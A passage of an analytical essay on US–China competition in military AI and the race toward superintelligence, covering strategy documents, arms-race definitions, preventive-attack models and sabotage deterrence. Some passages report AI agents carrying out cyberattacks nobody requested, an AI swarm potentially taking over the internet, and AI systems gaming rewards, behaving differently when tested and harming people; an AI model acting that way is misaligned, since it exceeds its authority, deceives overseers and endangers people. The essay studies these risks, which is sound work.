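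Still, the fear seems real. Countries with no quarrel with the United States reacted similarly. In April, Huanqiu argued that China needed the same capability. It noted that a South Korean newspaper had complained that Glasswing included no Korean companies, and that the head of Germany's central bank wanted the affected institutions to have access. The NSA's reported trials gave China a more specific reason to worry than Korea or Germany had. The evidence suggests that Mythos heightened a real fear among Chinese officials, while 360 mostly used that fear to speed up and sell something it already wanted to build.

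American fears also had some basis. Days before Chen's article, Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates at a university in Hunan, had used Claude to find several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Leaked documents appeared to show a state-backed Chinese platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure.

American users of Mythos could ease Chinese fears by following Buchanan's suggestion and reporting flaws in Chinese software to the companies that make it. But those companies have to pass these reports to the Chinese state, and some of their software also runs abroad. A report made in good faith might therefore give Chinese intelligence a way into foreign networks before the flaw was fixed.

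## The American and Chinese build-up of military AI

The United States and China are both building AI into their armed forces to analyse intelligence, choose targets and control drones. Since about 2015, strategists in each country have cited the other's progress as a reason to hurry, and many in both countries believe their own side is behind. Yet AI made up only about 1% of American defence spending in 2025, and some experts think "arms race" is the wrong name for the competition.

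The main public documents differ in how openly they name the rival.

| Document | Rival named | How it describes the competition |
|---|---|---|
| US Third Offset strategy, 2014–15 | China and Russia | They are eroding American technological superiority |
| Chinese AI development plan, 2017 | None | The major developed countries are competing for the lead in AI |
| US National Security Commission on AI, 2021 | China and Russia | They may field poorly tested AI weapons |
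| US Replicator programme, 2023 | China | It has more ships, missiles and people |
| US military AI strategy, January 2026 | None | The United States must stay ahead of "adversaries" in an "AI arms race" |
| Chinese five-year plan, March 2026 | None | "Hegemony and power politics" are a growing threat |

Chinese officials commonly use the last phrase to criticise the United States, so the authors may have had a rival in mind even though they didn't name one.

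### The Third Offset

In November 2014 the US defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced a search for technologies that would keep the American military ahead of Russia and China for another twenty years. As Breaking Defense's *Hagel Lists Key Technologies For US Military; Launches ‘Offset Strategy’* (2014) explains, an offset is a technological lead that makes up for an enemy's advantages. To offset the larger Soviet army, American planners had relied on nuclear weapons in the 1950s and on smart weapons, stealth and computer networks from the 1970s. Hagel's list for the third round included robotics, autonomous systems and big data.

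Hagel feared that the United States would lose its lead. Two months earlier he had told a defence industry audience that the country had a decisive edge but that its future superiority was "not a given". VOA noted that the Pentagon was still spending more than the next six or seven countries combined, although its research budget had fallen by more than 20% under President Obama.

Hagel's deputy, Robert Work, put AI at the centre of the strategy. In *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, Work (2015) said that at least two large states were spending heavily to match American guided weapons. He added that China was "investing heavily in robotics and autonomy", though he gave no figures. He described the strategy as deterrence and said he was planning against what rivals could do, "not necessarily intentions". Planning this way is prudent, but it means that the United States would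 respond in the same way to a security-seeking China and a greedy one.

Work also intended to show rivals some new weapons and hide others. "I want our competitors to wonder what's behind the black curtain," he said. This uncertainty may well deter an ambitious rival, but a frightened one will probably overestimate what is hidden. Work did not expect any American lead to last, because commercial companies were driving progress in AI and everybody would be able to buy the results.

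### AlphaGo and the Chinese plan of 2017

Chinese military writers followed all this closely. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examines 140 Chinese articles on military AI published between 1988 and 2022, mostly by officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics. In the earliest article, the writer already wanted China to feel "some sense of urgency" about American software for military decisions. Hardly anyone wrote about the subject again until 2015, just after Hagel's speech. Wang Li, who worked for a large state-owned defence electronics company, wrote in 2017 that the Americans were using the Third Offset to widen their lead, and that "being backward means being under the control of others".

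In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol, and the next year it beat Ke Jie, the best Chinese player. AlphaGo came from DeepMind, a civilian company in London that Google owned, but Chinese officers saw it as part of a growing American lead in military AI. The most cited of the 140 articles explained how the program worked and how commanders might use the same methods. Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defence University, who co-wrote it, discussed AlphaGo elsewhere alongside Deep Green, a Pentagon project to help commanders foresee how a battle might develop. He argued that an army could catch up in machinery by buying new equipment, and in networks by gradually building them. He thought AI was different: "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up." A war might also start before the side that was behind could catch up, as in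 the harsher version of the arming game.

Later in 2016 the White House published two reports on AI, which were mostly about civilian research. Many Chinese strategists concluded that the American government was making AI a national strategy. In July 2017 China's State Council issued its own plan, which resembled the American reports in its goals and many details. It aimed to make China the world's leading AI power by 2030 and called for AI in military command, wargaming and equipment.

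The order of events suggests that American actions influenced China, but does not show that fear was the main reason. An ambitious government would also copy a successful rival. Some Chinese AI programmes were older than AlphaGo, and the technology was improving so fast that interest would probably have grown even without Hagel's speech.

The Chinese military is preparing for what it calls "intelligentized" war, in which AI would do much of the work of finding targets, making decisions and controlling weapons. Kania (2017) traced the idea through Chinese military writings in *Battlefield Singularity*. The title refers to a point at which some Chinese officers expect fighting to become too fast for people to follow. Keeping people in charge of each decision could then be a liability, according to Lawfare.

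Chinese military theorists took some of their vocabulary from the Americans, whose plans they also feared. According to CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, they write about "human-machine collaboration", which was also one of the five parts of Work's Third Offset strategy. The Hoover Institution finds that China's reaction to that strategy shaped the Chinese military's priorities.

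### The American road to an "AI-first" force

In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, warned that the United States was not ready to compete in the age of AI. Most of its report of more than 700 pages was about moving faster, but one chapter dealt with the risks of AI in war. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) quotes the report's prediction that Russia and China would probably field AI systems less rigorously tested than American ones, and its advice to warn both countries that unsafe systems could start a conflict by accident. Paul Scharre led the group that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons.

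In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. She said its purpose was to counter China's advantage in numbers. By the deadline the armed forces had reportedly received only hundreds. A Chinese planner who believed the announcement would have prepared for a much larger force than existed, much as the Americans did when they believed Khrushchev's boasts about missiles.

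The current American strategy is a six-page memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed it on 9 January 2026. He ordered the armed forces to become an "AI-first" fighting force and started seven projects, including one on swarms, one on AI agents that help plan and run battles, and one meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". He wanted the newest commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release, and told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war".

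Trade journalists read the memorandum partly as an answer to China's military build-up (GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*). But two weeks later the administration published a defence strategy that was milder towards China than earlier ones and called for deterrence "through strength, not confrontation" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US Defense Strategy Downplays Threat of Confrontation With China*, 2026). The government was speeding up military AI while talking less about China, the most obvious reason for the hurry. Perhaps it wanted quieter relations with Beijing but still feared the Chinese military, or perhaps fear of China was not the main reason for the AI strategy.

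### China's new five-year plan

China published its current five-year plan in March 2026. In the English translation, EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, Chinese leaders promise to "fast-track the development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces and counter-capabilities" and to build an "intelligent military system". They say China's deterrent forces are meant to keep a global strategic balance. In the chapter on Taiwan, they promise to oppose "external interference", which in practice mainly means American support for the island.

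Tang's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* compares the defence chapters of China's new five-year plan with those of the two previous plans. The new plan includes unmanned and intelligent warfare, which neither earlier plan mentioned. It also introduces "green channels", faster ways for the military to adopt civilian technology. Much of the rest repeats older goals, which Tang takes as a sign that Chinese leaders are dissatisfied with the results so far.

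It is hard to tell how much of China's push into AI is a reaction to the United States. ICAS's *China's Fifteenth Five-Year Plan*, which discusses the version of the plan unveiled in October 2025, argues that American export controls had made the push a lasting part of Chinese policy, but that the United States appeared in the plan "only through its absence". DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) points out that this was the first five-year plan since the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips, but that official Chinese ambitions in high technology go back decades. The controls therefore can't have created those ambitions, though they probably made self-sufficiency more urgent.

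### Why strength in AI is hard to judge

Satellites cannot count military AI or cyber weapons. Scharre told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that a country can count a rival's aircraft and tanks and decide not to fight, but that it has no good way to find out whether its swarm software is better than the rival's, except to "fight them and find out". He thought this could make war more likely, because two governments that disagree about who is stronger may both expect to win.

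Civilian and military AI also overlap. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026) describes armed forces adapting commercial language models to analyse intelligence and select targets, and running them on commercial cloud services. A new data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia could therefore be serving civilian customers, the armed forces or both. Analysts will overestimate a rival's military capacity if they count all such data centres, but will miss most of what it could use in a war if they count none.

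Tests and demonstrations are a limited guide to how military AI would perform in war. Chinese companies have flown displays of more than 30,000 coordinated drones, and *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson, 2026) cites these as evidence that China leads the world in swarm-control software. But the drones in a display follow a planned route in friendly airspace, where nobody is jamming their signals or shooting at them. In Ukraine, Russian forces were already jamming satellite navigation in 2015, and Ukrainian drones crashed.

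Machine-learning systems often fail in situations unlike those in their training data, and an enemy will try to create such situations. A military may therefore not know how well its own system would work in a war, even after thorough testing. In 2019 the research organisation RAND told Congress that the Pentagon's testing was "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety" of its AI, according to Scharre. The Pentagon could hardly assess China's systems if it could not properly assess its own.

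### Two sides that each feel behind

In American politics, people often say that China is winning or has already won the AI race. Ferguson, a technology investor, calls the American military obsolete and "woefully unprepared" for war with AI and drones. The Chinese authors in the study of 140 articles mostly admire American AI, call their own military's progress "relatively lagging behind", and write more about catching up than overtaking. Jamestown's *New Quality Combat Forces Underpin Military Modernization* reports similar complaints in more recent Chinese articles, including warnings that technology alone will not be enough while the forces lack people who are both technically skilled and politically reliable.

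The American and Chinese militaries can both sincerely fear that they are behind. Suppose they are equally good at AI and each deserves 100 points on some scale. Each knows its own faults and gives itself 90, but can only place its rival somewhere between 70 and 150. If both prepare for the top of that range, each will conclude that it could be 60 points behind. In 1961, Roger Hilsman wanted American planners to see the highest possible number of Soviet missiles for similar reasons.

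Writers also have self-interested reasons to sound worried. People who write about military AI tend to believe in it, and saying that their country is behind helps justify more funding. Wang Li's employer, for example, makes military electronics. Li Hao and Du Yanbo, however, warned in 2022 that rushing AI into the Chinese military with only a vague idea of what it could do might bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". Their view was rare among the 140 articles.

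Not every official claims their country is behind. Hegseth wrote that the United States must "build on its lead", and Work was "absolutely confident" in American soldiers. But both men feared that the lead would not last, and expecting to lose a lead can make people hurry as much as trailing does.

### What the two sides learned from Ukraine and Iran

American officials were drawing lessons from Ukraine long before the full-scale invasion of 2022. Work described the fighting in eastern Ukraine in 2015 as a laboratory for future war. Ukrainian commanders had told the Americans that Russian artillery hit them within minutes after they switched on a radio. By 2025, Ukraine was making millions of drones. Ferguson reports that it carried out more than 800,000 successful drone strikes that year, and that drones now cause 70 to 80% of Russian casualties. The Special Competitive Studies Project's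 *Offset X Evolved* (2025), a revised American strategy for competing with China, drew on many visits to the Ukrainian front.

Americans usually conclude that their country needs far more drones, and software to control them. In December 2025 the Pentagon published a plan to increase drone production to 300,000 by 2027. Ukraine expected to make 10 million in 2026 alone, and Chinese manufacturers expected to make 8 to 15 million, most of them civilian. Chinese planners seem to have reached a similar conclusion, since their new plan prioritizes both unmanned forces and ways to counter them. In September 2025 the Chinese military's newspaper published an article predicting that air combat would "inevitably" become intelligentized, with uncrewed aircraft in the lead (The Washington Times (2026)).

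However, Ukraine is weaker evidence for AI than for drones. Scharre told Rodriguez that people still steered most of the drones by remote control and that the drones did not work together as a swarm. He also thought they had helped to freeze the front, because neither army could gather troops for an assault without the other seeing them. If that held elsewhere, drones would favour defence, which in Jervis's terms would make the security dilemma milder. Ukraine also used drone boats costing a few tens of millions of dollars to sink or damage Russian warships worth hundreds of millions. This should worry any government planning to send an invasion fleet across the Taiwan Strait or aircraft carriers to stop one.

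The American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was a much larger test of AI in targeting. Newsweek reported in November that Maven, a system made by the American company Palantir, had helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and by late November the Pentagon had not released its findings. At this speed, even a 1% error rate would mean ten wrong identifications in a thousand, and staff would have very little time to find them.

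Ferguson thinks the United States lost the war because it had too few drones. He argues that with tens of thousands of coordinated drones a day, American forces could have found many more Iranian launchers and perhaps kept the Strait of Hormuz open. He presents this as a plausible scenario and has no way to test it. The war also gives some support to a less popular conclusion, that finding and hitting targets faster is not enough to win a war.

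China published its five-year plan two weeks after the war began, too early for Chinese leaders to have included any lessons from it. They have reason to be impressed by the speed of American targeting, since China has not fought a war since 1979 and has little combat data of its own. A planner who saw only that speed would want to copy Maven. But Iran, a much weaker country, was able to hold out, and a planner who looked only at that outcome might decide that missiles, drones and well-hidden launchers were a better investment.

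### Is it an arms race?

Scharre thinks the competition is a security dilemma but not an arms race. His first objection to the term "arms race" is that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, more like electricity than a battleship, and that its largest effects on national power will probably come through the economy.

Scharre also applied the definition from Wallace's 1979 study of arms races and war. For Wallace, an arms race meant that two rivals' military spending grew abnormally fast because of their rivalry. Normal growth was 4 or 5% a year after inflation, and in an arms race it exceeded 10%. Scharre found nothing like this in military AI. One estimate put American military spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7% of the defence budget. In October 2025 he told Rodriguez that the share was roughly 1%, and called the contest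 an "adoption competition", in which the military that worked out how to use AI well would win.

One per cent of an American defence budget of about $850 billion is $8.5 billion. That would be 70% more than in 2020, or growth of 6 or 7% a year after inflation. But "roughly 1%" could mean 0.8% or 1.2%, which would put annual growth anywhere from 2 to 10%, and the two estimates may not count the same things. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in the 2026 fiscal year, about 1.3% of its budget request, but this broader figure includes the drones themselves as well as their software.

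Total military spending is a better fit for Wallace's test. Daily Catalyst's *The Most Technology-Obsessed Five-Year Plan in History* reports that China announced a 7% increase for 2026 and that the official budget probably understates the real one. The announced increase is above Wallace's normal range but below his threshold. In January 2026 President Trump called for an American defence budget of $1.5 trillion in 2027, up from about $1 trillion. That increase would easily pass the threshold for one country, although most of the money would not be for AI.

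Scharre is right that the figures up to 2025 do not show an arms race in Wallace's sense. But the test works less well for software than for ships. A government can move money from tanks to AI without spending more overall. More importantly, private companies pay for most of the technology. Bego reports that large American technology companies invested more than $300 billion in data centres and other infrastructure in 2025, at least thirty times the likely military budget for AI. Scharre correctly replies that most private AI investment is not for weapons, but Hegseth plans to use the "hundreds of billions" that companies have invested. If the armed forces can have each new model within a month of its release, their own AI budget is a poor measure of their strength.

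### The danger of haste

Scharre thinks the worst effect of racing would be unsafe weapons, and that talk of a race makes them more likely. A military that believes its rival is about to field a new system may cut short testing of its own. Militaries have strong reasons to want weapons that work, but deadlines can override those reasons. The developers of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem because they were behind schedule. In April 2000 the same problem caused a crash that killed 19 people.

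He also worries about a race to make war faster. Work asked in 2016 what the United States would do if its competitors built "Terminators" that made decisions faster, "even if they're bad". Each side might then hand more decisions to machines just to keep up. Automated trading has sometimes made prices in financial markets collapse within minutes. Exchanges now halt trading when that happens, but no authority could impose a similar halt on two armies.

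In his memorandum, Hegseth took almost exactly the position that Scharre warned against. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what its users intend. He listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" that officials must remove, and created a board that can waive any requirement not set by law. The memorandum does not prove that unsafe systems are in use, and military bureaucracies often outlast orders to hurry. Faster updates can also fix faults sooner. But Chinese officers can read the memorandum too, and those who want to shorten their own tests can now cite it.

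The case for haste depends on how much a short delay would help a rival. If a rival could win a war by fielding a better system three months earlier, some extra accidents might be worth accepting. Scharre argues that success has usually depended more on learning to use a technology than on having it first, and Work did not expect technical leads to last. If they are right, spending a few more months on testing would give a rival little advantage.

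### Ambition and profit

These programmes may have motives besides fear. The stated American goal is "dominance", and the president's order that Hegseth quotes connects it with prosperity as well as security. INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* argues that the January strategy deliberately combines military modernisation with economic competition. Chinese leaders also want more than safety. Daily Sabah's *China unveils five-year plan to 'dominate' AI, tech race* (2026) describes technological dominance as a core goal of the new plan, and China wants to bring Taiwan under its control.

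Companies also profit from alarm. Bego describes the rise of "patriotic tech", in which AI companies seek defence contracts and present their work as a service to the nation. Private investment in defence exceeded $48 billion in 2025. She warns that armed forces and technology companies could become dependent on each other, and that companies with enormous data-centre bills increasingly need government customers. The 2021 commission included senior people from Amazon, Oracle, Microsoft and Google. Tang thinks some of China's new language on adopting civilian technology came more from local governments and businesses than from senior officers.

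Commercial interest explains recent events better than earlier ones. When Work gave his speech in 2015, few large AI companies were looking for military contracts, and for years afterwards officials worried that engineers would refuse to work with the Pentagon. Hu Xiaofeng taught at a military university and had no obvious commercial interest. Fear of falling behind seems to have started much of the competition, and companies joined in once there was a lot of money to be made. Even now their interests do not always favour more weapons, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed.

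Rising spending does not distinguish between these explanations, because all of them predict it. Each government's reaction to evidence of the other's weakness would be more revealing. If American intelligence found that Chinese drone swarms could not cope with jamming, a government driven by fear would slow down, at least a little. An ambitious one would press its advantage, and contractors would look for another threat. The Kennedy administration kept building missiles after it learned that there was no missile gap.

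Each side's purchases are also evidence of its motives. Defences against drones suit a country afraid of attack, while large numbers of uncrewed landing craft would suit one that plans to take Taiwan. Many other purchases, such as targeting software, would suit both. Internal papers would be the best evidence, because they could show whether officials believed what they said in public. Historians could study the Admiralty's fears of 1909 in its own files, but the American and Chinese files on military AI are likely to stay closed for decades.

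## The race to superintelligence and the risk of preventive attack

Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, does not exist yet, but American and Chinese writers disagree about what would happen if one country built it first. Some fear that the winner could dominate everyone else permanently. A country that expected to lose the race might therefore attack before its rival could build superintelligence.

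### Decisive strategic advantage and trampling

A state has a decisive strategic advantage when its lead is so large that it could impose its will on all its rivals and keep that position. People who think AI could provide such a lead usually expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design better ones still. A small head start would then matter much more than it does now. If AI capability, on some scale, doubles every year, a country three months ahead of its rival is about 19% more capable. If capability starts to double every month, the same three-month lead makes the country eight times as capable.

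Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call it "trampling" when a country uses such an advantage to threaten another country's survival. They list ways the United States might gain the power to do this, including new weapons, devastating cyberattacks and very well-designed influence campaigns abroad. They call these capabilities speculative and doubt that any state could easily make itself safe from nuclear retaliation. But they argue that fear of trampling could drive other governments to attack, even if the advantage turned out to be impossible.

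### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published in June 2024. He wrote that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and that "the free world's very survival" would be at stake. He feared that an authoritarian state would use superintelligence to make its rule permanent. He also thought that racing could make AI safer, because a country with a comfortable lead could "cash in" part of it by slowing down to work on safety at the most dangerous moment. That country could then press others to accept international rules.

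In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as good as people at nearly all intellectual tasks. In its AI plan of July 2025, the Trump administration said the United States and its allies must win the race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, identify four assumptions behind this view: AGI is feasible soon, it would give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, a country's security depends on who controls AGI, and a rival is already racing or soon will be. If all four are true, the countries face a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced.

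The political scientist Sarah Kreps gives a different reason for speed in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). She thinks the period before AGI, when nobody knows how close a rival is, is the most dangerous, and that a faster and more open race would shorten it. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that speed makes companies and governments cut corners. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, and a state that believes it is racing for its survival has strong reasons to hide its progress.

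Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to slow AI development while staying ahead of China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that he had changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to accelerate its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. He believed that an extra year or two spent on safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

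But according to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei would slow American companies by no more than their lead over Chinese projects. He feared that China could otherwise "militarily dominate democracies". Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models lag by six to seven months covers only cyber skills, but if the American lead over China is similar, the United States could not gain a year or two by itself under this limit. It would need a longer lead or Chinese cooperation, and Amodei asked for both. He wanted Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) again ruled out a complete pause, because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

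China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. The complaint is fair, even if Amodei's reasons were good. A longer lead would give American companies more time to be careful, but China would have more reason to be afraid. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window".

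Amodei has a commercial interest too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit on everyone's pace could help Anthropic stay ahead, and chip controls would hold back Chinese companies whose models compete with its own. But a company with investors to please also loses something by slowing down. Amodei's interests are a reason to check his argument about China, but they do not make it wrong.

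### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

A state that wanted to overpower a nuclear power would first have to prevent nuclear retaliation. James Fearon, in his chapter of the same collection, thinks AI is unlikely to make this possible. The attacker would need either to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once or to build a nearly perfect defence against them.

To destroy the weapons, the attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles, and hit them all at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to work the first time, because nobody can rehearse such an attack. If there were 300 targets and the attacker had an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, its chance of destroying all of them would be only 5%. At 99.9% per target, the chance would rise to 74%, but without a realistic test the attacker could not know which per-target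 figure was right. The defender could also add decoys and further isolate its command systems from outside networks.

Fearon thinks a perfect defence would be even harder to achieve. Missiles can change course at random, and a country that could no longer rely on missiles might smuggle small nuclear bombs into its rival's cities. He asks why this should be impossible when drug smugglers get through despite great efforts to stop them. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

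Fearon also doubts that economic growth from AI would let one nuclear power conquer another. North Korea has a tiny economy and a population 7% the size of America's, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He therefore sees no good reason to race in a panic or to attack a rival's AI projects. He admits that his precautions would fail against an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons, and he offers no considered view on AI systems that themselves threaten security.

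Timing may be a weak point in his case. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) note that even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. The US Navy's new Columbia-class submarines will carry nuclear missiles until late in the century. If AI makes it possible to do decades of research in a few years, an attacker could find a weakness long before the defender could repair it. They propose preparing many different ways to retaliate, so that no single discovery could defeat them all, but concede that this could set off a destabilising arms race.

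Fearon makes a strong case that no sensible leader would plan such a first strike, but he gives less reason to think that leaders would not fear one. Soviet planners, for example, worried about the Pershing II even though it could not reach Moscow. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right.

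### When a declining state attacks

In 1995 Fearon showed that a rising state's commitment problem can lead to war even if both sides would prefer a bargain. Robert Powell, another political scientist, developed the argument in 2006. Their reasoning implies a simple condition for preventive attack.

Suppose two states divide something worth 1 point a year. One of them is declining. Its chance of winning a war is p this year and q from next year on. It gives next year a weight of d compared with this year, so owning everything for ever is worth 1/(1 − d). A war costs it c. It attacks now if

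p/(1 − d) − c > 1 + d × max[0, q/(1 − d) − c]

The left side is what the state expects from a war now. The right side is the most it can get from peace. Its rival can concede everything this year, which is worth 1. From next year on, the rival will concede only what the state could gain by fighting then, or nothing if fighting would no longer be worthwhile.

With p = 0.5 and d = 0.9, owning everything for ever is worth 10. If a war costs 1, the state attacks if q is below about 0.43, so even a modest decline is enough. Raising the cost to 3 lowers the threshold only to 0.41, because a costly war also weakens the state's bargaining position next year. But once the cost exceeds 4, the state never attacks, even if it expects to lose everything. Nuclear weapons keep the peace in the model because a nuclear war would surely cost more than four years' control of whatever was in dispute. A government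 that cares little about the future won't attack either, and at d = 0.5 it wouldn't do so even if war cost nothing.

As in the arming game, leaders' willingness to attack depends a lot on how bad defeat would be. The model counts losing everything as zero, which may be too mild for subjugation. If leaders were certain that a rival would trample them, and scored both being trampled and losing a war at −5, they would accept a war costing up to 6. At −100, they would accept one costing up to 44. If a nuclear war costs 100, a strike with a one-in-ten chance of causing one has an expected cost of about 10. Leaders would therefore hold back if they scored the two outcomes at −5 but attack if they scored them at −100.

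Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think a country might take a similar risk if it could see that its rival's AI was going through an intelligence explosion.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Sabotage takes far fewer resources than war. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argued that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace, an arrangement they called "mutual assured AI malfunction". If one country seemed close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would disable its project, so no country would gain by trying. The rivals would begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoiled the training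 of new models. If that failed, they could attack power plants or bomb data centres. They also proposed building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

Chinese hackers have already gained hidden access to American energy companies. Whatever their original purpose, that access could help them cut the power to a data centre in a preventive attack.

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after a surprise attack. But nuclear retaliation follows an attack that nobody could miss, while a saboteur has to act before any attack, on evidence that a rival is about to build something dangerous. As with cyber weapons, that evidence would be poor, and an intelligence explosion might be over before a government had decided what to do. If the government's analysts had a 5% chance each year of wrongly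 concluding that a rival was about to succeed, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years would be 40%.

It is also unclear whether sabotage would work. Stuxnet did not end Iran's nuclear programme. A country that expected sabotage would spread its computers out, hide them or put them underground, which would make its progress harder to follow. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney replied to the proposal in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and if they were not, the next step would be to bomb a nuclear power.

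Hendrycks and his co-authors could answer that governments may resort to sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, and that clear rules would then be better than none. This seems right. Clear warnings and well-placed data centres would make any sabotage less dangerous, but they would not make it reliable enough to prevent a race.

Experts disagree widely about the chance of a preventive attack. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end, and Zachary Burdette and his colleagues at the research organisation RAND at the low end. The main reason to expect restraint is that the two leading countries both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues, citing RAND, find it hard to imagine either going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research. They add that many leaders probably regard superintelligence as science fiction. Leaders would have less reason for restraint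 if AI kept improving and they began to take the idea seriously. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a possible cause of war.

The low estimate seems more convincing for an open attack in the next few years than for covert sabotage, which leaders could order without believing they were starting a war.

### Promising not to trample

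Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could lower the risk by showing that it would not trample other countries even if it could. They say this is in America's own interest, because a preventive war with China would be a disaster even if the United States won.

Their proposal would be hopeless if China were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it. But China may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it first, or that the United States would want to use it against anyone. If Chinese leaders gave each of these three steps a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones happened, they would see a 12.5% chance of all three. In the preventive attack model, suppose that the declining state either loses everything next year or keeps its present strength. With a war cost of 1, it attacks if the chance of losing everything is above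 about 17%. With a cost of 3, the threshold rises to 44%. American reassurance might therefore help even if it didn't completely convince China.

One way to reassure a rival is to "tie hands", which means making a promise that would be harmful to break. An American president could publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty and risk a loss of reputation by going back on it. One problem, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that this harm may look trivial once AI has made the country far stronger. An aggressive government could make the promise, wait until it had the advantage, and then break it. American voters might not object if they thought the country had gained.

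The type shift problem is that a state's intentions change. A sincere president may leave office or be tempted by so much power. If each new president had a 90% chance of keeping the promise, the chance that five in a row would keep it is 59%. A shorter promise is easier to believe. China might need reassurance only until it had caught up or found some other protection. If that took two presidencies, the chance that both presidents would keep the promise is 81%.

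Patell and Guest also consider "foreclosure guarantees", actions that would make trampling very difficult or impossible. Their practical options include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that guide how AI models behave, using hardware to keep AI from gaining certain capabilities, and changing war powers. Other ideas, such as escrow, may depend on technology that does not exist. Hardware limits would probably reassure a rival more than a written specification, because a government that controls a model can rewrite its specification. But hardware limits would help only if the rival could check them.

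Patell and Guest argue that the American government should make promises about AI systems even though private companies are building them, because the government already buys AI from these companies and Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo as part of American state power. Stan reports that Liu Shaoshan, one of the Chinese researchers who responded to Amodei in September, said an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people describe AI as deciding national security. The Chinese government would probably give little weight to an American promise that did not cover companies.

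### The case against racing

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. The main argument for racing is that superintelligence would give the winner overwhelming power. If that is true, a rival has a strong reason to attack first, the winner's leaders might use the power against their own citizens, and losing control of the technology would be much more dangerous.

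Unlike the other dangers, loss of control threatens both countries, whichever wins. Rendall and colleagues explain that developers train AI by rewarding the behaviour they want, and capable systems often find other ways to earn the reward. A system can also behave well in training for reasons its developers don't know, then act differently elsewhere. Recent models can often detect when someone is testing them. A superintelligent system could harm people without hating them, since it might need resources they depend on. In a 2023 survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

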